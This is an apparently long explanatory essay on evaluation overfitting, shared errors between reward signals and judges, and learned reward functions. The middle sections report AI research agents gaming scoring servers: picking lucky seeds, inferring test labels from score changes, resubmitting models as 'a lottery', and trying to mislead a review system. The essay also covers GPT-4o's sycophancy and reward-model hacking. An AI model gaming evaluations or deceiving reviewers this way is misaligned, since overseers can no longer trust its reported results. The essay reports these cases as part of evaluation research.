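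Recht and colleagues distinguish an *adaptivity gap*, which arises when models fit the quirks of a particular test set, from a *distribution gap*, which arises when the new examples differ in kind from the old. They attribute most of the drop in accuracy to the distribution gap. The new images seem to have been slightly harder, and when the researchers used only the easiest of them, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original ImageNet levels.

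The other study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019), covered more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Each had a public leaderboard, which participants could consult throughout, and a separate test set, which Kaggle used only once, to determine the final ranking. The study compared the two rankings and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Blum and Hardt had already suggested a reason. People who use the test data only to check whether a new model clearly beats the old one are in effect following the Ladder. Large test sets also help. They usually have 10,000 examples or more, according to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), which is at least 20 times as many as the chatbot team has. Kaggle also limits how often people can submit. None of this protects a small validation set that a fast automated search can query freely.

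### How often automated tuning makes things worse

More recent evidence comes from hyperparameter optimization, the automated search for good settings, such as the learning rate, before or between training runs. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, define overtuning by following the search's front-runner, the configuration with the best validation score so far:

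$$\text{overtuning} = \text{true error of the current front-runner} - \text{lowest true error of any front-runner so far}$$

To compare tasks, they divide the overtuning by the largest true improvement that any front-runner made over the first configuration. Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 20%, a later front-runner gets down to 15%, and the search ends on one with 16%. The overtuning is 1 percentage point and the largest improvement is 5, so the relative overtuning is 0.2. A value above 1 means that the search ended on a configuration worse than the first. An inflated validation score is not overtuning by itself, because the last front-runner may still be the best one.

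Schneider and colleagues reanalysed seven large collections of tuning runs, leaving out runs in which tuning had made almost no true difference. About 60% of the remaining runs had no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. But in about 10%, the search ended on a configuration worse than the first. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others it affected more than half the runs and was severe in over 15%.

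In one collection, the odds of overtuning were 47% lower with 5,000 examples than with 500. Repeated cross-validation, which averages the score over many different splits of the data, lowered the odds there by 38% compared with a single split. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off about three-quarters of the way through a budget of 500 configurations.

Most of these runs used random search or a fixed grid, so earlier scores did not affect which configurations were tried next. The figures therefore mainly reflect repeated evaluation on the same noisy data, with hardly any of the adaptive feedback that makes the voting attack so effective. The researchers also examined Bayesian optimization, which does use earlier scores to choose the next configuration. Overtuning was slightly more common with it than with random search, but about a quarter smaller when it occurred.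 One possible reason is that Bayesian optimization fits a smooth model to the scores, which may even out some of the noise. Adaptive search is therefore not always worse, because its effect depends on how it uses the scores.

### Nine agents with unlimited submissions

AI agents can use the scores in ways that a tuning algorithm cannot. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 worked on how to train a strong model when only a weaker model can label its training data. This open problem in alignment research is a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than they are.

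The weak teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong student 4 billion. In the main task, the student had to predict which of two chat answers was better, much as a reward model does. The measure of success was the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's accuracy} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy after training on true labels} - \text{teacher's accuracy}}$$

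If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and a student trained on true labels is right 80% of the time, then a student that reaches 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days (800 hours of combined work), at a cost of about $18,000. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, and they shared findings and code.

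The agents had no direct access to the test labels, but they could send predictions to a server as many times as they liked and get back a PGR score each time. The researchers acknowledge that this essentially turned the test set into a validation set, and the agents exploited this in two ways.

The first was to pick lucky random seeds. A seed fixes the random parts of a training run, such as the order of the examples, so the same method gives slightly different results with different seeds. In the extreme case, an agent tried many seeds, kept the best-scoring model, used it to train the next generation of models, and repeated the process.

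The second was to infer test labels from changes in the score. An agent changed its prediction for one example and resubmitted the rest unchanged. If the score went up, the new prediction was right. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. On a test set of 500 examples, about 500 such submissions would reveal every label, whereas the voting attack gets only 71% of the labels right with as many submissions. A Ladder with a 2-point margin would have hidden these changes, since one label in 500 moves the accuracy by only 0.2 points.

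Limiting the number of submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. At any practical limit, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. This makes sense, because finding out five labels takes only about six submissions.

It is unclear how much of the 0.97 came from such tricks. Five labels would hardly change the score on a test set of reasonable size, but seed-picking over many generations could change it more. Tests on data that the search had not used are better evidence, and they show that at least some of the improvement was real. The researchers applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding tasks, adjusting only the settings. The agents' best method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the student's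 untrained guesses, which were much weaker there.

A trial at production scale was less successful. The researchers adapted one of the top methods to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's training infrastructure, but the 0.5-point improvement was within the noise. The method uses the strong model's preferences between answers to correct the weak teacher's labels, and on the production data those preferences were too faint. The researchers suspected that they had not elicited the preferences well, since they had tried only one simple question format, so a better adaptation might have worked.

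### Shortcuts that passed the out-of-distribution test

The researchers ran the main search on chat data because the agents had found ways to score well on mathematics and coding without using the weak teacher or the strong student's abilities. The task in both domains was to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In mathematics, the agents noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct. In coding, they grouped solutions by which language model seemed to have written them and found that some groups were correct more often than others. They also wrote tests for the code and ran them.

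The researchers had tried to prevent shortcuts, for example by including equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs at each difficulty level. For each task, they had also set aside an out-of-distribution test split, whose data differed systematically from the training data. The mathematics split used problems from a different competition, and the coding split used harder problems. The shortcuts worked on these splits too.

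A test split exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that split. These splits contained different problems, but the researchers had probably collected the solutions in the same way. The most common answer can also be the best guess for problems from another competition, and a language model that writes better programs for easy problems will probably also write better ones for hard problems.

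More data from the same source would not have helped either. Fresh examples reveal lucky seeds and inferred labels, which belong to the adaptivity gap, but a shortcut that holds throughout the source works just as well on fresh examples. To find it, researchers need a dataset built differently, with other sources of problems, solutions and labels. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets. Even then, some shortcuts may go undetected because they hold in every dataset the researchers have.

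### Ten alignment failures and three kinds of evaluation

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes a successor study with much stricter evaluation. It covered ten undesirable behaviours in AI models, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours looking for ways to train it out of a small open model. The agents submitted trained models instead of predictions and never saw the test questions, so they could no longer work out labels one at a time.

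The study used three kinds of safety evaluation:

| Evaluation | How the study used it |
|---|---|
| Three to five public benchmarks | The agents optimized a combined score |
| One hidden benchmark | The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods |
| Petri, an audit in which an AI auditor invents scenarios and converses with the model | The researchers chose nothing on it |

The combined score was the geometric mean of a method's results across the benchmarks, where each result was the share of the gap between the starting score and a perfect score that the method closed. A method that left any benchmark at its starting score therefore scored zero overall.

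For all ten failures, the method at the top of the agents' leaderboard also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Nobody had yet used that benchmark to choose a method, so this was a fair test. The researchers then took several leading methods for each failure and picked the one that did best on the hidden benchmark, which, as they point out, made it a validation set from then on. They tested the chosen methods with Petri, and the trained models behaved better than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

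Using several benchmarks proved important. The researchers had one team optimize a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or tool output hijack a model. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2.0% on a second and −11.9% on a third, where performance got worse. Three more teams each optimized one jailbreak benchmark, training 453 models between them. Their winning methods improved results on the benchmarks they were optimizing, but the average change on measures the teams had not seen was close to zero.

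A gain of 70.9% on one benchmark is unlikely to be due to chance. The method had probably learned something real about that benchmark that did not apply to the others. Some single-benchmark methods simply made the model refuse more. On one jailbreak benchmark, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for those that passed.

Chance affected the comparison with human researchers. The agents' result for each failure was the best of roughly 150 scores, and Chen and colleagues say this biases it upwards. The benchmarks had about 200 questions on average. If 150 equally good methods each had a true score of 50% on a benchmark of that size, the best measured score would be about 9 points too high. Combining several benchmarks reduces this bias.

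On deception, the agents' methods closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six human proposals closed an average of 20%. That difference is far too large to result from picking the best score. But the best human proposal did much better than the average one, and according to a summary by Anthropic, the agents' advantage over it was only 20%. Selection could explain a noticeable part of that smaller advantage. The humans also had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing a score.

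The agents sometimes exploited the noise on purpose. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases agents imitated a benchmark's format in their training data, and in eight they tried to mislead the system that reviewed their proposals. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only resubmitting helped, and only one resubmission reached the top three on a leaderboard, with a method that was already effective. The researchers reported none of the flagged methods as winners.

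Pass-or-fail checks can also become less reliable with repeated use. The researchers rejected methods that clearly harmed general abilities, but with only about 200 questions on following instructions, a model could lose some 11 to 13 points before being rejected. All ten winning methods scored lower on this measure than the untrained model, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain all ten. The search rewarded safety gains and did not penalize losses too small for the check to detect.

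The audit also suggests that the last part of the search achieved little. For each of two failures, the researchers ran Petri on four methods from different places on the leaderboard. Lower scores are better on its ten-point scale. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, a method near the middle of the leaderboard scored 2.5 and the winner scored 2.1. On deception, the figures were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7. The methods near the middle had already achieved nearly all of the improvement, even though benchmark scores kept rising from there to the top. Leakage would produce this pattern, but with only eight methods tested, the audit could have missed a small further improvement.

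### How long a held-out layer stays useful

Any further layer of data would develop the same problem as the hidden benchmark. Suppose the chatbot team uses its first 500 comparisons to search through 1,000 reward models, a second 500 to choose among ten finalists, and a third 500 to measure the winner. The limit for a single choice implies that picking among the finalists inflates the winner's score on the second set by at most 4.8 points on average. The score on the third set is unbiased, provided the team accepts the result, whatever it is.

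If the team dislikes the result and goes back to searching, it is now selecting on the third set as well. A pass mark doesn't solve this, because an inadequate model will eventually pass by luck, as with the safety test for aligned systems. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) recommends keeping several test sets and turning the current one into a validation set after each round.

Layers still help, because each is used to make far fewer choices than the one before, but they use up labels. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier work in which holding back a separate set to pick the final configuration made the results worse, because it left less data for the search.

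In another part of the same study, Chen and colleagues lost Petri as an independent final check because they had agents optimize its score directly. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 5 and tried to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best method had closed 65% of the gap, close to the 72% of the released Opus 4.8. That 65% is the highest of many scores on the audit that guided the search, so it needs to be checked with a new test, just as the benchmark scores needed to be checked with Petri.

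## When the criterion and the reward signal share the same errors

New test data can expose a lucky seed or a label that an agent has worked out, but not a mistake that the labellers make every time. Suppose the same people labelled the chatbot team's 500 comparisons and reward model C's training data, and they tend to prefer longer answers even when the extra words add nothing. C has then probably learned to reward length, and the same people will reward it again when they rate the trained chatbot.

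### How the error reaches the criterion

Let $q$ be the true quality of an answer. The reward signal measures $q + b$ and the selection criterion measures $q + a$, where $a$ and $b$ are errors. Suppose everything is normally distributed and the errors are independent of quality, though not necessarily of each other. When selection on the signal raises its average by one point, quality rises by the usual fraction for a noisy score, $\mathrm{Var}(q)/(\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(b))$, but the criterion rises by

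$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Cov}(a,b)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(b)}$$

Both fractions also hold for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If all three variances are 1 and the errors correlate at 0.5, each one-point rise in the signal raises quality by 0.5 points and the criterion by 0.75, so a third of the criterion's rise is error. If the errors are uncorrelated, the criterion rises exactly as fast as quality on average, however strongly training optimizes the signal. If the errors are identical, the criterion rises point for point with the signal, so it never reveals a problem.

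The overlap can also decide which signal a team adopts. Suppose the team trains one chatbot on signal A and another on signal B, and its criterion gives 0.3 points for each unit of length:

| Signal | Quality added | Length added | Criterion's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0 units | 1.0 |
| B | 0.6 | 2 units | 0.6 + 2 × 0.3 = 1.2 |

The team picks B and loses 0.4 points of quality. It would make the same mistake with any criterion that gave more than 0.2 points per unit of length.

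More labels of the same kind make the team more likely to pick B, the worse chatbot. Suppose the difference between the two chatbots' ratings on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 2. The team then picks B 69% of the time with 25 prompts, 84% with 100 and 99% with 500. Extra labels reduce the sampling noise, which is the only reason the team ever picks A. A criterion with twice as much noise but no bias toward length would pick A with those same probabilities, so the team should prefer it at any sample size.

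The team also can't find the error by studying the ratings more closely. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves this for any number of judges. Adding any quantity, such as 0.3 points per unit of length, to the true quality of each answer and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged. The ratings therefore look the same whether people are right or wrong to value length. To tell which is true, the team needs evidence from outside the ratings, such as whether people who got the longer answers were better able to solve their problems.

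### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI released an update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

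Before the release, OpenAI ran the new model on its offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and the results generally looked good. In A/B tests, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's experts who had talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the experts did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the good test results and the testers' unease, and it launched the update because of the positive signals from users.

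The released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's explanation of the cause is more tentative than its first-hand account of the events. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have combined to make the model sycophantic. It believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened broadly. OpenAI did not report a training run without the thumbs signal, so its account does not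 show how much that signal contributed.

Thumbs ratings were part of the new reward signal and also one of the measures in the A/B tests, so if users give more thumbs-up to answers that agree with them, both had the same error. The offline evaluations had a related weakness, because two measures can also share an error by leaving out the same thing. A test that ignores sycophancy overrates a sycophantic answer by the full amount of harm the sycophancy does, and so does a reward signal that ignores it.

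Lambert (2025), writing from outside OpenAI, guesses in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that the company trained a reward model to predict the thumbs ratings and that it proved too easy to over-optimize. Lambert also suggests that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. Users did both in the thumbs data and in the A/B tests, whereas the expert testers judged the model against OpenAI's written principles for its behaviour. The testers' judgement was vague, but its errors were probably different from the users' errors.

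OpenAI has since committed to treating problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early testing phase in which users could give direct feedback. Of these changes, giving more weight to testers' concerns does the most to reduce the errors that the review shares with the reward signal. The early testing phase may do little if its volunteers also like to be agreed with, although their written comments could reveal things that a thumbs-up does not.

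### Estimators that resemble the criterion

Statisticians have found the same problem where no human taste is involved. A researcher can choose among many estimators of how much a treatment would help each patient, but cannot check their predictions directly, because each patient either gets the treatment or doesn't. One solution is to fit another estimator to held-out data and choose the candidate whose predictions are closest to that estimator's. Curth and van der Schaar (2023), in *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets*, predicted that such a criterion would favour candidates built on its own assumptions. They called this *congeniality bias*, after the psychological term for preferring information that fits one's beliefs.

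The algebra explains why. If the criterion's estimate is off by $a$ and a candidate's by $b$, the average squared distance between them is

$$E[(b-a)^2] = E[b^2] + E[a^2] - 2E[ab]$$

If $a$ is the criterion's error and $b$ is a candidate's error, the mean squared distance between the two signals is $E[b^2] + E[a^2] - 2E[ab]$. The middle term is the same for every candidate, and the last term reduces the distance for candidates that make the same errors as the criterion. Suppose $E[a^2] = 1$. A candidate with a mean squared error of 1.0, uncorrelated with the criterion's error, has a distance of 2.0. Another with a mean squared error of 1.5 and $E[ab] = 0.4$ has a distance of 1.7, so it ranks higher even though it is less accurate.

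Curth and van der Schaar tested this on simulated patients, for whom they knew the true effects. Each of their ten candidates combined one of five estimation strategies with either linear regression or decision trees. When a criterion failed to pick the best candidate, they recorded what it picked instead. Criteria that used a fitted estimator often picked candidates with the same strategy as that estimator. Almost all criteria based on linear regression favoured linear candidates, and those based on trees favoured trees. The criteria and candidates had been fitted to separate data, so the bias came from their shared assumptions.

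Criteria that compared predictions with a "pseudo-outcome" were less biased towards their own strategy and seemed to work best overall. A pseudo-outcome is most commonly the patient's observed outcome adjusted by some auxiliary estimates. It is noisy for any one patient, but more of it comes from the data and less from a finished model. This is a reason to judge reward signals by observed outcomes rather than by another model's output, even if the outcomes are noisier.

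### Language models that make the same mistakes

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, so it matters how often models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another, and found that two models often give the same answer when both are wrong. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

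*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how shared errors affect judging. Nine judges decided whether other models' written answers to difficult questions were correct, without seeing the right answers. A large Qwen model accepted 71% of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from a large Llama model, even though the small Qwen model was less accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. The correlation between similarity and score was still 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for the judged model's accuracy, and it tended to be higher for the smaller judges.

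Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. These results are correlations, since nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities, and they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions. But if the trend continues, AI judges will become less independent of the systems they grade as developers rely on them more.

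Training a model on another model's answers directly makes the two more similar. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a student model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged contests between the students. The leakage score measures how far a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate with both students' teachers, as a percentage of that average. A score of 24% could mean that a student wins 62% of contests when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other teacher does.

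The students of GPT-4o and Gemini had a score of about 24% when both students started from the Mistral 7B model. The score was lower for more distant relationships between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relationship to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Another model in the same series | 8.9% |
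| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

In the second row, the judge's preferences passed through an intermediate model and still reached the student. None of the students had trained on a judge's scores.

The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to do so identified the right student 82% of the time. When Li and colleagues used another model to rewrite the answers in a more neutral style, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini students fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Much of the bias therefore seems to come from style and format. Mathematical questions, which have definite answers, showed the least leakage. The scores for GPT-4o and Llama students, however, were close to zero. Leakage was also much lower, at 5.2%, when students trained on the teachers' preferences between answers instead of imitating the teachers' answers.

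### Why adding judges soon stops helping

A panel of judges should be more reliable than a single judge if the judges make different mistakes. Suppose $J$ judges have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$. As Afrin and Shihab note, the error in their average score has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

The first term shrinks as the panel grows, but the second approaches $\rho\sigma^2$. The panel has the same variance as $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges, a number that never exceeds $1/\rho$. With $\sigma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.5$, going from one judge to four lowers the variance from 1 to 0.625, while an unlimited number of judges would lower it only to 0.5. Four judges whose errors correlate at 0.25 would lower it further, to 0.44.

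In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how strongly errors correlated among nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and no number of similar judges could be equivalent to more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, whereas independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while the expected number for independent judges is less than one. People also disagree on some of those items, so a judge marked wrong may have sided with a sizeable minority. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap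 between the panel and independent judges.

Newer results look similar. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one model had the right answer.

Disagreement within a panel is a poor warning sign because it measures only errors the judges don't share. In the equal-variance model, average disagreement is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)(J-1)/J$, which falls to zero as $\rho$ approaches 1. A panel with one large common error can therefore be unanimous, and a training method that penalizes disagreement would not stop a chatbot from exploiting that error.

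Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found shared errors in reward models for language models in *Helping or Herding?*. They trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, using five versions of the base model that differed only in their pretraining random seed. The reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but disagreed more once a policy had been optimized against one of them. Reward models built on the same base version also overrated the answers the others scored highest. Ensembles worked best when each member had a different base version. In a summarization task with best-of-64 sampling, the summaries these ensembles chose beat the original policy's 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles built on a single base version and 85.3% for single reward models.

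All the reward models in the ensemble shared some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and rejected answers were in list form, but after training against an ensemble, about 50% of the model's answers were. In another task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes errors less likely.

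Coste and colleagues had been more optimistic about ensembles, perhaps because their labels came from a gold model. Those labels could not contain a systematic human bias for every reward model to learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences for the helpfulness and summarization tasks, as the chatbot team does.

Eisenstein and colleagues also tested the chatbot team's situation almost directly. They evaluated the trained policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and again with a separate language model that was not trained on that data. They found more overoptimization with the separate model. The larger reward model therefore scored the policies too highly, even though it was more accurate than the reward models it was used to check.

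Ensembles still help somewhat. Afrin and Shihab had up to five reward models choose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. Averaging the scores of all five raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over using one model, and made the winning scores less inflated. More elaborate ways of combining the scores were not clearly better than the plain average. The system producing the attempts was very weak and got only about 3% of them right, so the gain may differ for stronger systems.

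### Removing one bias can strengthen another

If the chatbot team discovers that its labellers favour longer answers, it can correct the criterion by subtracting 0.3 points per unit of length. Signal B's score then falls to 0.6, below A's. But suppose a signal D adds 0.5 points of quality and makes the chatbot sound 3 units more confident, and the labellers give 0.2 points per unit of confidence. D scores 1.1 and beats A, so the team again adopts a worse signal.

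Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a similar shift when they corrected a reward signal. They trained a small Llama model against one of the Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, with and without a penalty for length. The strongest penalty had these effects:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
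| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the shift in both. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which takes words and tends to get lower scores from reward models. The experiment does not show whether trivia accuracy fell because of overconfidence or because the model had fewer words to work out its answers.

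A check on existing answers can miss such a shift entirely. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful correction, a shift to another bias and an overcorrection can all produce exactly the same scores on a fixed set of answers, even if the true quality of every answer is known. These cases differ only in the model the developer starts from, and so in the answers that training leads to. The chatbot team's 500 comparisons are one such fixed set.

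A check that pools answers to different prompts can miss a length bias that affects best-of-n sampling, which compares answers to the same prompt. One published method for removing length bias estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, it cut the average pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the four strongest reward models now gave higher rewards to shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original one, whether that had favoured longer or shorter answers. When one of the reward models was used to select answers to mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 3.6 points after the correction.

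Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning, and none reported enough evidence to rule out a shift to another bias. Twelve found that the trained or selected answers improved, but did not measure the effect on a stated list of other biases. The proposed remedy is to optimize against the corrected reward, starting from at least two different models, and then measure the quality of the resulting answers and any changes in length, confidence and sycophancy. This can rule out a shift only among the features the developer measures, and it still requires a measure of quality that does not share the reward model's errors.

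## Learning the reward function from an outer objective

The chatbot team has only chosen among existing reward models. It could instead adjust one reward model until the chatbots it trains do well on a further measure, which researchers call an *outer objective*. An inner loop trains a policy on the current reward function, and an outer loop changes the reward function to raise the policy's score on the outer objective.

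A team that can measure a chatbot's performance well enough to adjust its reward model could also train the chatbot directly on that measure. The usual reason for learning a reward function instead is that real learners are limited, and a limited learner may do better on the designer's objective when it trains on something else.

### Why a limited learner may need a different reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, defined the *optimal reward function* for a given learner as

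$$r^* = \arg\max_r E[F(h)]$$

Here $h$ is the lifetime history of a learner that learns from the reward $r$, $F$ is the fitness of that history, and the average is over a range of environments. The optimal reward doesn't have to resemble the fitness.

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated animal lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness goes up by one for every step on which it isn't hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but the animal can't eat while it is thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty. The best of 3,240 scores is partly luck, but luck would not explain why every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also penalized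 thirst. Fitness peaked when the thirst penalty, the difference between those two values, was 0.04. Some reward functions with larger penalties produced animals that were rarely thirsty but had low fitness.

*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) describes a more extreme case. A simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Only one worm is present at a time, at the end of a corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan far ahead, but it sees a worm only when it is standing on it, and it doesn't remember where it has already looked.

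The researchers searched for the best mix of a reward for eating and a reward for novelty. The novelty reward for an action is $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in that place. The best mix weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989.

| Bird | Worms eaten in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Trains on the designer's objective (eating only) | 2 |
| Moves at random | 1,200 |
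| Trains on the best mix | 14,900 |
| Remembers where it has looked | 23,060 |

The bird did far worse than chance when its reward was the designer's objective. The novelty reward made up for much of the bird's missing memory by leading it to places it hadn't visited recently.

The benefit of a different reward depends on the agent's limitation. In another experiment, the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. A different reward helped at intermediate planning depths. It made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight steps ahead, which was enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an unlimited agent never gains from a reward that differs from the designer's.

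### Two loops joined by the chain rule

These experiments tested each reward function by simulating the learner with it, which is too slow if the reward function is a neural network with many parameters. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (Zheng, Oh and Singh, 2018) showed how to adjust such a network by gradient steps while the policy is still learning. In the main experiments, the policy plays Atari games, the designer's objective is the game score, and the reward network adds a learned bonus to that score.

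Let $\theta$ stand for the policy's parameters and $\eta$ for the bonus network's. Each round has three steps:

1. The policy plays, and the program records its actions and its score.
2. The inner update changes the policy so that it earns more score and bonus combined: $\theta' = \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J^{\text{score+bonus}}(\theta)$.
3. The outer update changes the bonus network so that the *updated* policy earns more score: $\eta' = \eta + \beta \nabla_\eta J^{\text{score}}(\theta')$.

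The bonus doesn't appear in the score, so it can affect the score only through the policy. The chain rule gives the size of that effect:

$$\nabla_\eta J^{\text{score}}(\theta') = \nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{score}}(\theta') \; \nabla_\eta \theta'$$

The term $\nabla_\eta \theta'$ measures how much a different bonus would have changed the policy update, and $\nabla_{\theta'} J^{\text{score}}$ measures how much a change in the policy affects the score.

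For example, suppose a policy presses one of two buttons, and only button A scores a point. The chance of pressing A is a logistic function of a single number $\theta$. Both $\theta$ and the bonus for pressing A start at 0, so the policy presses A half the time. All step sizes are 1. The inner update raises $\theta$ to 0.25 and the chance of pressing A to 56%. If the bonus had been one unit larger, $\theta$ would have risen by a further 0.25. Each unit of $\theta$ now adds about 0.25 to the chance of pressing A. The outer gradient is the product of these two rates, about 0.06. The bonus for A rises to 0.06, and the next inner update pushes slightly harder towards A.

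Zheng and colleagues compared policies with and without the learned bonus on 15 Atari games and several simulated robots, and the bonus improved performance on most of them. The Atari comparison is somewhat biased towards the bonus, because the researchers plotted the best results from a search over two settings that the ordinary policy doesn't have. The method evaluates a bonus by the effect of a single policy update, so it may undervalue a reward like the bird's novelty reward if the benefit takes many updates to appear.

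### Language models that write reward functions

An outer loop can also search over reward functions written as computer code. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010) evolved small programs as reward functions, including for the hungry and thirsty animal. Its experiments suggested that such a search is especially useful when the learner has to cope with many environments, when its environment changes, or when its lifetime is short.

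Eureka, which Ma, Liang and colleagues published in 2023, used a language model instead of random mutation. GPT-4 read the code of a robot simulator and a description of a task, then wrote 16 reward functions. The system trained a policy on each and scored the policies with a fitness function the designers supplied, such as how often the robot succeeded. GPT-4 was then given the best reward function and statistics from its training run, and wrote 16 more. After five rounds, the resulting reward functions beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks. The comparison used the same fitness function that had guided the search, so it could not reveal errors in that function.

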